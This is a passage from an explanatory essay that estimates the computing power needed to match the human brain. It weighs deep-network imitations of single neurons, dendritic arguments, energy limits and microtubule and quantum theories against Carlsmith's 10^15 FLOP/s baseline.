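Here τ is the memory unit's time constant in milliseconds, and λ is a fixed number that controls how fast the memory can change. With a τ of 25 milliseconds, κ is about 0.96, so the unit keeps about 96% of its value from one millisecond to the next. The unit thus uses a single time constant where the TCN needs dozens of separate weights.

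A variant called the Branch-ELM saves more parameters by first adding up the inputs on each of 45 imitation branches, so the small network receives 45 numbers instead of 1,278. The table compares these models with a point neuron and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older type of artificial network that also has a memory. All of them imitate the same simulated cell.

| Model | Parameters | Spike AUC |
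|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | 1,280 | 0.9117 |
| One hidden layer of 128 units | about 7 million | 0.9769 |
| Seven-layer TCN | about 10 million | 0.9911 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | at least 0.991 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | at least 0.991 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | at least 0.991 |
| Smaller Branch-ELM | 5,329 | above 0.9915 |

The TCN has nearly 8,000 times as many parameters as the point neuron, while the smaller Branch-ELM has about four times as many. More than half of the Branch-ELM's parameters are ordinary synaptic weights, since it has 45 branches with 65 inputs each. Spieler and colleagues found that the ELM neuron also predicts better than the earlier networks for a given amount of compute.

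The point neuron still predicted the spikes much less well than any of the other models. Spieler and colleagues suspect that their fitted version may never have reached its spiking threshold, but a similar model without a threshold scored only 0.9255. The ELM neuron also needed between 10 and 20 memory units to predict accurately, far more than the usual simplified models of neurons have, and it did much worse without its hidden layer. The simulated cell does combine its inputs in a complicated way, but a small model can reproduce the result, and the Branch-ELM's success suggests that inputs within a branch combine almost linearly.

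Part of the Branch-ELM's advantage comes from anatomy that the researchers built into it. Neighbouring inputs in the data usually belong to neighbouring synapses, and the model did worse when the researchers assigned inputs to branches without regard to this order. The layer counts of the two designs also aren't comparable. An ELM neuron has one hidden layer but reuses it every millisecond, so information can pass through that layer many times before it affects a spike.

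The ELM result shares the other limits of the original study. It still models only one simulated rat cell, and Spieler and colleagues accept that the size of the model depends on what counts as a good enough fit. Parameters also aren't operations, so estimating the whole brain's FLOP/s requires further assumptions, including how often each model neuron has to update. But the 2021 result is no longer evidence that copying this cell takes millions of parameters.

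### Human neurons and rat neurons

Human pyramidal cells are larger than those of rats, so a result from a rat cell might understate the complexity of a human brain. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint that led to a 2026 paper in the journal PNAS, compared simulations of 12 human and 12 rat cells from several layers of the cortex. They trained a TCN of the same size, with three layers of 128 units, to copy each cell and measured how well it did. They then converted the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index (FCI):

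FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

The index is 0 at an AUC of 0.999 and 1 at an AUC of 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.3803 and the rat cells 0.2244, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network made roughly twice as many ranking errors on a typical human cell as on a typical rat cell. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares one human and one rat layer 2/3 cell, and the human cell was harder to copy at every network depth.

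Aizenbud and colleagues traced the difference to both the synapses and the shape of the dendrites. When they gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by less. Human synapses made cells of both species harder to copy. In the simulations, human synapses have more NMDA conductance than rat synapses and a steeper response to voltage. Changing either property alone had only a small effect. Aizenbud and colleagues note that the biological evidence for the steeper response is mixed.

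Among 58 measurements of a cell's shape, the total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index, explaining 74% of its variance. The number of branches between forks explained only 29%. A combination of 23 measurements explained all of the variance, which is uninformative because a formula with 23 adjustable coefficients and a constant can fit almost any 24 data points.

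The index can rank cells, but it can't show how much more compute a human cell needs. Its value depends on the network used to measure it, although Aizenbud and colleagues found that the ranking stayed much the same with two-layer and seven-layer networks. A higher score also doesn't mean a cell needs a very deep network. The team's data release on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists AUCs between about 0.992 and 0.998 for the three-layer networks. For all 24 cells, including the human ones, these networks exceeded the 0.991 standard that the seven-layer network met in 2020.

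That comparison isn't exact, because the cells in the newer study were simpler in one respect. Their dendrites had NMDA receptors but no active channels, so they couldn't produce calcium spikes or the unusual dCaAPs that Gidon and colleagues recorded in human tissue. Aizenbud and colleagues explain that few models of active dendrites have been checked against experiments. Human cells might score higher if the simulations included these channels.

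The title of Hebrew University's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (2026), goes well beyond these results. The study didn't measure intelligence or test whether networks of high-scoring cells perform any task better than networks of low-scoring ones.

### Complexity at different scales

How complex a neuron appears also depends on how closely researchers look at it. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter because a short ruler follows every bay. The paper's main example is an imaginary neuron with two branches. Each branch has three inputs that are either on or off:

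chance of a spike = 0.06 + 0.40 × (number of branches with all three inputs on)

The neuron has a 6% chance of spiking when neither branch is fully active, 46% when one is, and 86% when both are. Predicting spikes by adding up a separate effect for each of the six inputs captures 55.0% of the information that the inputs carry about the spikes. The rest lies in their combinations. The same method can capture 81.3% of the available information when given only one value for each branch, and 98.9% when given only a single value at the soma.

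The neuron follows the same rule in all three cases, but the coarser the view, the more it looks like a simple sum. The coarser views also contain less total information about the spikes, so the 98.9% is a share of a smaller amount. Dehghani applies this to a recent analysis of recordings from many neurons at once. In the mouse recordings, the separate effects of a fairly small number of other cells accounted for more than 90% of the uncertainty about a neuron's activity. This result is compatible with complicated processing inside each cell, because recordings at that scale can't show what happens in the dendrites.

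Dehghani's point weakens some arguments that neurons are simple, but it doesn't support a high compute estimate either. Dehghani thinks the right level of detail depends on what one wants to observe or change. For a brain compute estimate, the relevant thing to observe is the performance of the whole brain, which none of these single-cell studies tested.

### Predicting a neuron and matching its abilities

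A neuron can be hard to predict without being able to do much. Meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane's path, but nobody could use the hurricane for the supercomputer's other work. Likewise, a network that can imitate a neuron may have many abilities the neuron lacks.

For example, a programmer can retrain all of the TCN's roughly 10 million weights for another task. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that if a neuron is like a deep network, learning at its synapses changes only the first layer, while the later layers stay fixed because they represent how the cell's membrane and channels work. So the neuron can learn only a small part of what a network of the same size could.

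The layers needed to imitate a neuron may do less useful work than the layers of an image classifier, because much of the imitating network's computation may go into reproducing exact spike times that don't matter for recognising an image. Comparisons between brains and AI systems can easily miss this difference. Timothy Lillicrap of the AI company DeepMind, for example, suggested to Quanta Magazine that if each neuron is like a five-layer network, an image classifier with 50 layers might be equivalent to ten real neurons. That would follow only if the layers in both networks did the same amount of useful work.

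Training a model of the neuron itself, as Jones and Kording did with their branching trees, tests its abilities more directly than measuring the size of a network that imitates it. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) trained a simulated rat layer 5 cell to classify images and sounds, and the cell did much better than a perceptron or an integrate-and-fire neuron. However, a standard artificial network can perform such tasks too.

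Idan Segev, another co-author of the 2021 study, proposed making artificial networks more neuron-like by replacing each simple unit with a small deep network that represents a neuron. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Quanta Magazine that it was an open question whether this would bring any computational advantage. Each new unit would take more compute to run, so a network with the same compute budget would have fewer units. It would improve only if the extra ability of each unit more than made up for the smaller number.

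## How much compute would a brain of complex neurons use?

If every neuron in the brain needed its own seven-layer network, the brain would use about 2×10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the 10^15 that Carlsmith considers probably enough. Carlsmith calculated the larger figure from the 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues. That estimate depends heavily on which network represents a neuron and how many neurons need one.

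### From one network to a whole brain

The seven-layer network makes a new prediction for every simulated millisecond. Nearly all of its work consists of multiply-accumulates, steps that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Each one counts as two FLOP. In the first layer, each of the 128 units takes in 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds. In the other six layers, each unit takes in the outputs of the 128 units before it, again over 35 milliseconds:

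first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiply-accumulates

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million multiply-accumulates

Carlsmith rounds the total up to 10 million per millisecond and scales it to the brain:

10^7 multiply-accumulates × 2 FLOP × 1,000 milliseconds per second = 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron

2×10^10 FLOP/s × 10^11 neurons = 2×10^21 FLOP/s

The study's lead author told him that the estimate for one neuron looked about right. By that estimate, a V100 chip, at 10^14 FLOP/s, could run about 5,000 neurons. A whole brain would take 20 million V100s, which would cost $200 billion at the 2020 price of about $10,000 each.

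The true figure could be higher. The simulated cell had 1,278 inputs, but its heaviest input stood for about 10,000 synapses. Giving each of those synapses its own input would enlarge the first layer and make the total about five times larger. A more accurate imitation, or one with finer time steps, would also take more compute.

The figure could also be lower, even with the same network. Most inputs are silent in any given millisecond, so most of the first layer's multiplications are by zero. At the highest input rate, about 16 spikes arrive per millisecond, or 560 in the 35-millisecond window. A program that processed only those spikes would need about 72,000 additions in the first layer instead of 5.7 million multiply-accumulates. The other layers would still need the same computation, so the total for the brain would fall only to about 7×10^20 FLOP/s.

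Carlsmith also gives a figure of 10^24 FLOP/s, with a question mark, for running the original biophysical simulation for every neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues had reported that their network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation, so he multiplied the network's compute by roughly 1,000. But running time depends on how well each program uses its hardware as well as on how many operations it performs.

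Counting operations suggests a much smaller gap. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, the classic description of how ion channels produce a spike, takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for a single compartment. At that rate, the simulated cell's 639 compartments would need about 800,000 FLOP per millisecond, compared with the network's 20 million. The cell's additional channels, its synapses and finer time steps could easily raise the simulation's total tenfold or more, but the simulation would still need about as much compute as the network. If so, the network saves little or no arithmetic compared with simulating the membrane directly, and is a poor guide to the minimum compute a neuron needs.

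### Fewer neurons and smaller networks

Most of the brain's neurons are very different from the one in the study. About 69 billion of them, or 80%, are in the cerebellum, and about 50 billion of those are granule cells. Granule cells have few synapses and responded almost linearly in the simulations by Ujfalussy and colleagues. The cerebellum accounts for about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use.

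Using the seven-layer network only for the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives 3×10^20 FLOP/s. The cerebellum would still need some model because, as Carlsmith points out, tasks such as neurosurgery may depend on it, but a simple one adds almost nothing to the total. Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons.

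Changing the network matters far more. The ELM neuron of Spieler and colleagues runs its small network once per millisecond and uses each weight about once each time. That makes roughly two FLOP per parameter per millisecond, plus a little more to update the synapse traces and memory units. For the Branch-ELM with 8,104 parameters:

8,104 × 2 FLOP × 1,000 milliseconds per second = 1.6×10^7 FLOP/s per neuron

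The table applies the same method to the other versions and adds two simpler models for comparison.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons | FLOP/s for the cortex only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 2×10^10 | 2×10^21 | 3×10^20 |
| ELM neuron, 53,000 parameters | 1×10^8 | 1×10^19 | 2×10^18 |
| Branch-ELM, 8,104 parameters | 2×10^7 | 2×10^18 | 3×10^17 |
| Branch-ELM, 5,329 parameters | 1×10^7 | 1×10^18 | 2×10^17 |
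| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1×10^6 | 1×10^17 | 2×10^16 |
| Izhikevich | 1×10^4 | 1×10^15 | 2×10^14 |

The first four models imitate the same simulated cell about equally well, but the compute they use varies by a factor of more than 1,000. Most of the 2×10^21 figure therefore came from the design of the first network that worked. The two simpler models cover only whether a neuron fires, and leave out dendrites and the compute needed to handle each synapse.

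With a Branch-ELM for every cortical neuron, the brain would still need a few hundred times more than 10^15 FLOP/s. How much of that excess is necessary depends partly on the model's time step. Carlsmith guesses that in many parts of the brain, though not all, only the rate of spikes matters and not their exact timing. If a step of 10 milliseconds were enough, the compute needed would fall by another factor of ten. But some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to differences of less than 10 microseconds, and a model with steps that short would need 100 times more compute than one with millisecond steps. Carlsmith suspects that such neurons are rare, or that they combine many less precise inputs.

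None of these figures includes learning. Artificial networks are usually trained with a backward pass that takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so adding one would roughly double the estimate. Several of Carlsmith's experts favoured an increase of about this size. Konrad Kording suggested a larger one, because the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has many more channels than synapses. Glia are a smaller concern, because there are only about as many of them as neurons and each uses about 3% as much energy. Even if each glial cell used as much compute as a neuron, glia would at most double the total.

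### What a branching tree allows

Carlsmith also reports a general argument for low estimates that he attributes to Dario Amodei. It concerns the shape of a dendrite and doesn't require a good imitation of any particular cell.

The argument assumes that dendrites work roughly as in the two-layer model, by applying nonlinear functions to sums of inputs. Because a dendrite is a branching tree, signals merge on their way to the soma and each input follows only one path. A tree can't have more merge points than inputs, just as a knockout tournament with 1,000 players has only 999 matches. This limits the number of nonlinear functions, and therefore how much extra arithmetic they can require.

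Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. He allows 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear function, which is generous for the simplest ones. A point neuron then costs:

1,000 additions + 10 for the soma's function = 1,010 FLOP

With ten dendritic subunits of 100 inputs each, the cost is:

10 × (100 additions + 10 for the subunit's function) + 10 additions at the soma + 10 for the soma's function = 1,120 FLOP

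Each subunit adds 11 FLOP, of which 10 compute its function and one adds its result at the soma. There can be at most 1,000 subunits, so dendrites can add at most 11,000 FLOP, or about 11 times what the point neuron uses.

The limit would not hold if every subunit received every input. Ten subunits would then need 10,000 additions, and each further layer could multiply that number again. The seven-layer network is wired this way, with all 128 units in its first layer receiving all 1,278 inputs. The Branch-ELM adds up neighbouring inputs first, as a dendrite does, which is one reason it needs much less arithmetic.

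But the comparison holds only if the point neuron performs all 1,000 additions at every step. The usual brain compute estimates count FLOP for a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond. The point neuron then uses 1 FLOP for that spike and 10 for the soma's function, or 11 FLOP per millisecond. Some dendritic functions have to be computed even when no spike arrives, because the voltage in a branch keeps changing between inputs. If 100 subunits each have to compute their function every millisecond, they add 1,100 FLOP, and the neuron uses about 100 times as much compute as the point neuron. With 1,000 subunits, it uses about 1,000 times as much.

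Carlsmith lists both factors as possible increases and accepts that the tree argument doesn't exclude them, but they don't lead to 10^21 FLOP/s. A neuron with 100 subunits needs about 1.1×10^6 FLOP/s, so 10^11 neurons need about 10^17 FLOP/s. The total rises to about 10^18 with 1,000 subunits per neuron, and to 10^19 if each neuron has 10,000 inputs and a subunit for every input. A more realistic number of subunits is about 25, the number of separate NMDA spikes that simulated human cells can produce, and the brain would then need about 3×10^16 FLOP/s.

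A simulation may also be able to avoid updating every subunit every millisecond. Paul Christiano, then another adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several steps and compute all its spikes for that period at once.

The argument has gaps. It assumes that each nonlinear function takes little compute and doesn't have to run many times in a row. A model in which signals flow only inwards also leaves out the spikes that carry information from the soma back into the dendrites, although distant branches still have to communicate through the tree. Various experts Carlsmith consulted were sympathetic to the reasoning, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical. He also doubted that even the detailed simulations in common use capture everything a neuron does. A neuron can have a few dozen of some 200 to 300 types of ion channel, and he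 said that methods for measuring the properties these simulations need had improved very little in 20 years. Another expert, Eric Jonas, thought active dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more compute than simple addition. Starting from 10^15 FLOP/s, that would mean 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

### Imitating the retina

Researchers have also trained deep networks to predict the spikes of retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's signals to the brain. Like the network for the cortical cell, these use a lot of compute per neuron. Carlsmith estimates that a network for salamander cells needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, and one for primate cells about 10^8. A human retina has about a million of these cells, so the two networks imply 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for all of them. Moravec estimated only 10^9 instructions per second for the retina.

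Scaling these results up to the whole brain gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on whether one scales by mass, energy use, number of neurons or number of synapses. Applying the same scaling factors to Moravec's figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

The salamander network shows how uncertain estimates of compute per neuron can be. It needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, the same as the network for the cortical cell. Almost all of that is used in the early layers to process the image, and their results can be reused for many cells. Predicting 2,500 cells at once would need only about 2.2×10^10 FLOP/s, which is more than 2,000 times less compute per cell, though the cells are just as complex. Multiplying the compute of a one-cell network by 10^11 neurons doesn't account for any sharing of this kind.

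The network also uses a surprisingly large amount of compute in total for what it does. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^10 FLOP/s to identify objects in ten pictures per second, and those pictures are larger than the salamander network's 50-by-50-pixel inputs. Carlsmith suspects the retina networks use much more compute than the retina's job requires, partly because they have to reproduce spikes. He treats them as only weak evidence for high estimates, but thinks the pattern deserves more study, especially with networks designed to use little compute.

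### Estimates from 10^15 to 10^43

Other estimates range much more widely, mainly because their authors counted different things. Carlsmith's review includes several that allow for more than simple synapses.

Kurzweil's upper figure of 10^19 calculations per second uses the same connection count as his lower one. He allowed 1,000 calculations each time a connection operates, to cover nonlinear interactions in the dendrites. Apart from that allowance, the figure is high mostly because he assumed that every connection operates 200 times per second. At Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same connection count and allowance give only 10^16 to 10^17 calculations per second.

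The philosopher Paul Thagard (2002) estimated 10^21 calculations per second by counting proteins as processors. In the passage that Carlsmith quotes, Thagard multiplies a billion by 100 billion and gets 10^17 instead of 10^20, so his total deserves little weight even if proteins do count as processors. Tim Dettmers's estimate from dendrites and Jack Tuszynski's from microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, also come to about 10^21. This agreement is little evidence for the figure, since the three counted different things.

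The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) stayed closer to standard neuroscience. He counted 40 FLOP per spike to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades, at least 10 for learning, and more to compute whether the neuron fires. His lower bound for the brain was 6×10^16 FLOP/s.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated the compute needed to simulate a brain at many levels of detail, from groups of neurons down to single molecules, and didn't commit to one level. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has likewise given two figures, 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the brain and about 4×10^29 FLOP/s for one that includes its molecules.

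| Source | What the calculation covers | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Groups of neurons | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Sarpeshkar | Synapses, learning and firing | 6×10^16 FLOP/s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Networks of spiking neurons | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Kurzweil | Synapses and dendritic nonlinearities | 10^19 calculations/s |
| Thagard | Proteins | 10^21 calculations/s |
| Carlsmith | A seven-layer network for each neuron | 2×10^21 FLOP/s |
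| Sandberg and Bostrom | Chemicals involved in metabolism | 10^25 FLOP/s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | States of protein complexes | 10^27 FLOP/s |
| Markram | Molecules | 4×10^29 FLOP/s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 FLOP/s |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on copying brains into computers, participants favoured a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. They had a particular interest in brain emulation, and copying a brain is a stricter goal than matching what it can do.

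Carlsmith uses a computer chip to show how much the choice of level can inflate an estimate. A V100 has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP for every transistor at every tick and conclude that it performs 2×10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Nobody can check a brain estimate this way, because nobody knows which parts of the brain correspond to transistors.

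Some estimates are also lower than those in the table. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 1,000 copies of a brain-sized artificial network would need about 1,000 graphics chips, or one per copy. This assumes a network that already has the brain's abilities, which the essay treats as still missing.

### What the brain's energy allows

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, connects energy to computing by setting a minimum on the heat released when a machine erases one bit, a single 0 or 1:

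minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3×10^−21 joules. Since 20 watts is 20 joules per second, the brain can erase at most:

20 / (3×10^−21) = about 7×10^21 bits per second

Sandberg published a higher limit in 2016, 1.6×10^22 operations per second, because he used 1.3×10^−21 joules per erasure. The formula gives that value with the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm, so he probably used the wrong one. The difference of a factor of 2.3 hardly matters for estimates this rough.

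But a single FLOP can erase several bits. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces 8 or 9, so a machine that keeps only the sum erases about 7 or 8 bits. At that rate, the brain's energy would allow about 10^21 FLOP/s, and 2×10^21 FLOP/s would take more than 40 watts even with perfect efficiency. The brain therefore can't be doing the seven-layer network's arithmetic the way an ordinary computer would.

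This doesn't prove that a computer could match the brain with less compute. A machine can in principle avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. A physical process can also take a great deal of compute to simulate while erasing almost no bits, so the molecular estimates in the table can exceed the limit by factors of 1,000 to more than 10^21. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more compute than the limit suggests, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive.

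Real neurons probably operate far from the limit. A 1998 analysis by Simon Laughlin and colleagues found that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy for the information they handle. Dividing 7×10^21 by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 erasures per second, which is much closer to the estimates from counting synapses. But cells use only about ten times the theoretical minimum energy to build proteins, according to a 2017 study by Christopher Kempes and colleagues. If much of the brain's computation took place in molecular machinery that efficient, the brain's energy budget would allow a far higher estimate.

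### How likely are the high figures?

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and he puts the probability that more than 10^21 is required below 10%. These probabilities are his own degrees of confidence, not the output of a statistical model. He says dendritic computation is probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute it takes to model whether a neuron fires. He also warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

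He found that much of the disagreement among experts comes from where they place the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that anything more is necessary. Anthony Zador, for example, expects something like an integrate-and-fire neuron to be adequate. Others start from the cell's known complexity and want evidence before leaving any of it out. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a worm, recommends planning for the most demanding case until the question is settled. Several experts admitted that opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, partly reflect gut feeling, training or a wish for their own research to matter.

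A forecast has to use some number now, so the first approach seems more reasonable for that purpose. Nobody knows how far a neuron can be simplified, which justifies a wide range but isn't evidence that the answer lies near the top. The main evidence for 10^21 was the size of one network, and that evidence became much weaker when Spieler and colleagues matched the network's accuracy with about a thousandth of the arithmetic. Recent work such as *GATE* and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* hasn't adopted the high figures either.

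Larson's worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, also shows that computing power isn't always what holds researchers back. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even a simulation with a seven-layer network for every neuron would take only about 6×10^12 FLOP/s, a small fraction of what a single V100 can do. Yet Larson told Carlsmith in an interview that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

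## Do microtubule and quantum theories raise the estimate further?

Some of the highest figures for the brain's computing power come from counting protein molecules in microtubules, which are structures inside neurons. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, and the physicist Jack Tuszynski have proposed totals between 10^25 and 10^28 operations per second. The lowest is ten billion times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

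Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, found in almost all animal and plant cells. Their walls consist of a protein called tubulin, whose molecules join in pairs (dimers), usually with 13 dimers to a ring. The tubes stiffen the cell, and motor proteins walk along them carrying cargo, including genetic messages bound for the synapses. Tuszynski (2006) points out that disrupting the tubes stops all this transport.

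Biologists agree on that much, but whether microtubules also process information is disputed. People often conflate three separate claims. The first is that tubulin molecules switch between states much as the parts of an ordinary computer do, which would add a huge number of operations to the brain's total. The second is that microtubules are quantum computers. The third, which the physicist Roger Penrose argues, is that human understanding involves something no computer can do, in which case no number of FLOP/s would be enough to reproduce it.

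### Counting tubulin

The idea that microtubules work like ordinary computers came before the quantum theory. Hameroff (2014) recalls modelling them as switching circuits in 1982 and then, with several physicists, as cellular automata, which are grids of simple units that all update in steps, each according to its neighbours' states. *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, describes a 1990 simulation in which each tubulin could take different shapes, and electrical forces from its six neighbours determined which one it took next. Patterns of shapes moved along the tube and produced new patterns when they met.

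Hameroff turned this into a number for the whole brain in Skeptiko's *133. Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, a podcast interview:

10^8 tubulins per neuron × 10^7 switches per second = 10^15 operations per second per neuron

10^15 operations per second × 10^11 neurons = 10^26 operations per second

By this count, a single neuron does as much as Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for a whole brain. Hameroff has also used other values. The New Atlantis reported that he gave 10^25 for the brain in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The 10^26 figure doesn't depend on the quantum theory he is best known for. He told Skeptiko that he had reached that figure "without even bringing in the quantum business".

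Tuszynski made his estimate in a 2006 lecture at a nanotechnology workshop and called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He started from the number of states a tubulin dimer can be in. Each dimer has two flexible tails that can stand up or bend down onto the surface, which gives four combinations. He allowed four states for an electron hopping between places inside the dimer, and two for whether the dimer has used the energy in its GTP, a fuel molecule. Together these give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states per dimer. A medium-sized microtubule has 1,250 rings of 13 dimers, or 16,250 dimers.

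From this, Tuszynski concluded that a microtubule holds about 100 kilobytes and a neuron about a gigabyte, so a brain of 10^10 neurons holds 10^19 bytes. The states can change about once per nanosecond, and multiplying 10^19 bytes by 10^9 changes per second gives 10^28 FLOP/s.

The arithmetic contains an error. A unit with 32 states stores five bits, so 16,250 dimers store about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes instead of 100. But Tuszynski also used a tenth of the usual number of neurons, so the two roughly cancel. Sources also disagree about the total. Carlsmith lists it as 10^21 FLOP/s, the figure that seemed to agree with Thagard's and Dettmers's. The lecture gives 10^28, and so does Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. That higher figure is the top of the range in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, which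 adds that some of the estimates it reproduces don't look credible.

A more serious problem is that Tuszynski and Hameroff both count every possible change of state as a useful operation. A glass of water contains about 10^25 molecules, and the bonds between them rearrange roughly every picosecond (10^−12 seconds). By the same method, the water would perform about 10^37 operations per second. A change of state counts as computing only if it depends reliably on some input, and it matters to the brain's abilities only if it affects what the neuron does.

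Tuszynski's case for such a link comes from simulations in which ions moving along a microtubule could change the positions of the tails. Spikes move large numbers of ions, so he suggested that they might also change the state of the microtubules. Inputs could reach the microtubules this way, but nobody has shown that patterns of tubulin states compute anything in a living neuron or that the results influence its spikes. One of his three factors is also doubtful as a fast switch, because a dimer normally uses its GTP once, soon after it joins a microtubule, and can't replace it until it comes off again.

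### Checking the estimates against the brain's energy

Landauer's principle limits a 20-watt brain to about 7×10^21 bit erasures per second, which rules out most ways of reaching these totals. The table shows how much power each estimate would need if every operation erased one bit, and the largest fraction of operations that could erase a bit within 20 watts.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Minimum power if each erases one bit | Share that could erase a bit at 20 watts |
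|---|---|---|---|
| Hameroff, 2009 talk | 10^25 | 30 kilowatts | 1 in 1,500 |
| Hameroff, Skeptiko interview | 10^26 | 300 kilowatts | 1 in 15,000 |
| Tuszynski | 10^28 | 30 megawatts | 1 in 1.5 million |

These figures are generous because they assume perfect efficiency and leave no energy for pumping ions or running synapses, which use much of the brain's supply.

Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle get around the limit. But to perform 10^26 operations per second on 20 watts, it could lose at most 2×10^−25 joules per operation. The 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute noted that the best reversible circuits at the time still released about 100 times the theoretical minimum, or roughly 3×10^−19 joules if that minimum is Landauer's. Microtubules would have to be more than a million times as efficient as those circuits, and more than 100 million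 times as efficient to reach Tuszynski's total.

They would also have to avoid mistakes. Correcting an error erases at least one bit, because it discards the information about what went wrong. At 10^26 operations per second, fewer than one switch in 15,000 could therefore go wrong, even though water and ions constantly strike the molecule. The surrounding heat can flip a tubulin tail without any other energy source, but those flips are random and don't compute anything.

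The energy argument therefore rules out the estimates unless microtubule computation is almost perfectly reversible, which neither Hameroff's count nor Tuszynski's gives any reason to expect. Quantum computing is one known way to compute reversibly, since an isolated quantum system loses no information as it changes, but it works only while the system stays isolated.

### Quantum computing in a warm brain

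Hameroff and Penrose developed their quantum theory in the 1990s and called it orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. In quantum physics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. Physicists disagree about what happens when a measurement finds it in only one. Penrose proposed that gravity causes the change. A superposition of two arrangements of mass would collapse into one of them by itself after an average time of:

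τ = ħ / E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds, and E_G is a gravitational energy that grows with the difference between the two arrangements, so a superposition of more different arrangements collapses sooner.

In *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?*, Hameroff (1998) describes how this would work in neurons. Tubulins would enter superpositions and carry out a kind of quantum computation until they reached Penrose's threshold and collapsed, and each collapse would be a moment of conscious experience. The microtubules would also regulate synapses, so the results could affect behaviour. Hameroff and Penrose linked these collapses to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second. A superposition would therefore have to last about 25 milliseconds, for which the formula gives an E_G of about 4×10^−33 joules. They calculated that this would require about 2×10^10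 tubulins.

Keeping that many molecules in superposition is difficult because contact with the surroundings destroys the superposition, a process called decoherence. In *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would take about 10^−13 seconds for a microtubule and 10^−20 seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. The processes involved in thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Orch OR needs a microtubule's superposition to last more than 100 billion times longer than he calculated.

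Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had tested the wrong model. He had assumed a wave of electric charge in two places along the tube at once, whereas Orch OR involves individual proteins, each in two shapes at once, that differ by a much smaller distance. They also argued that he should have treated the proteins as dipoles, whose positive and negative charges largely cancel at a distance, and used a different value for how strongly the surrounding material weakens electric forces. With these changes, his formula gave superpositions lasting between 10^−5 and 10^−4 seconds. They also pointed out that his formula made superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists usually find.

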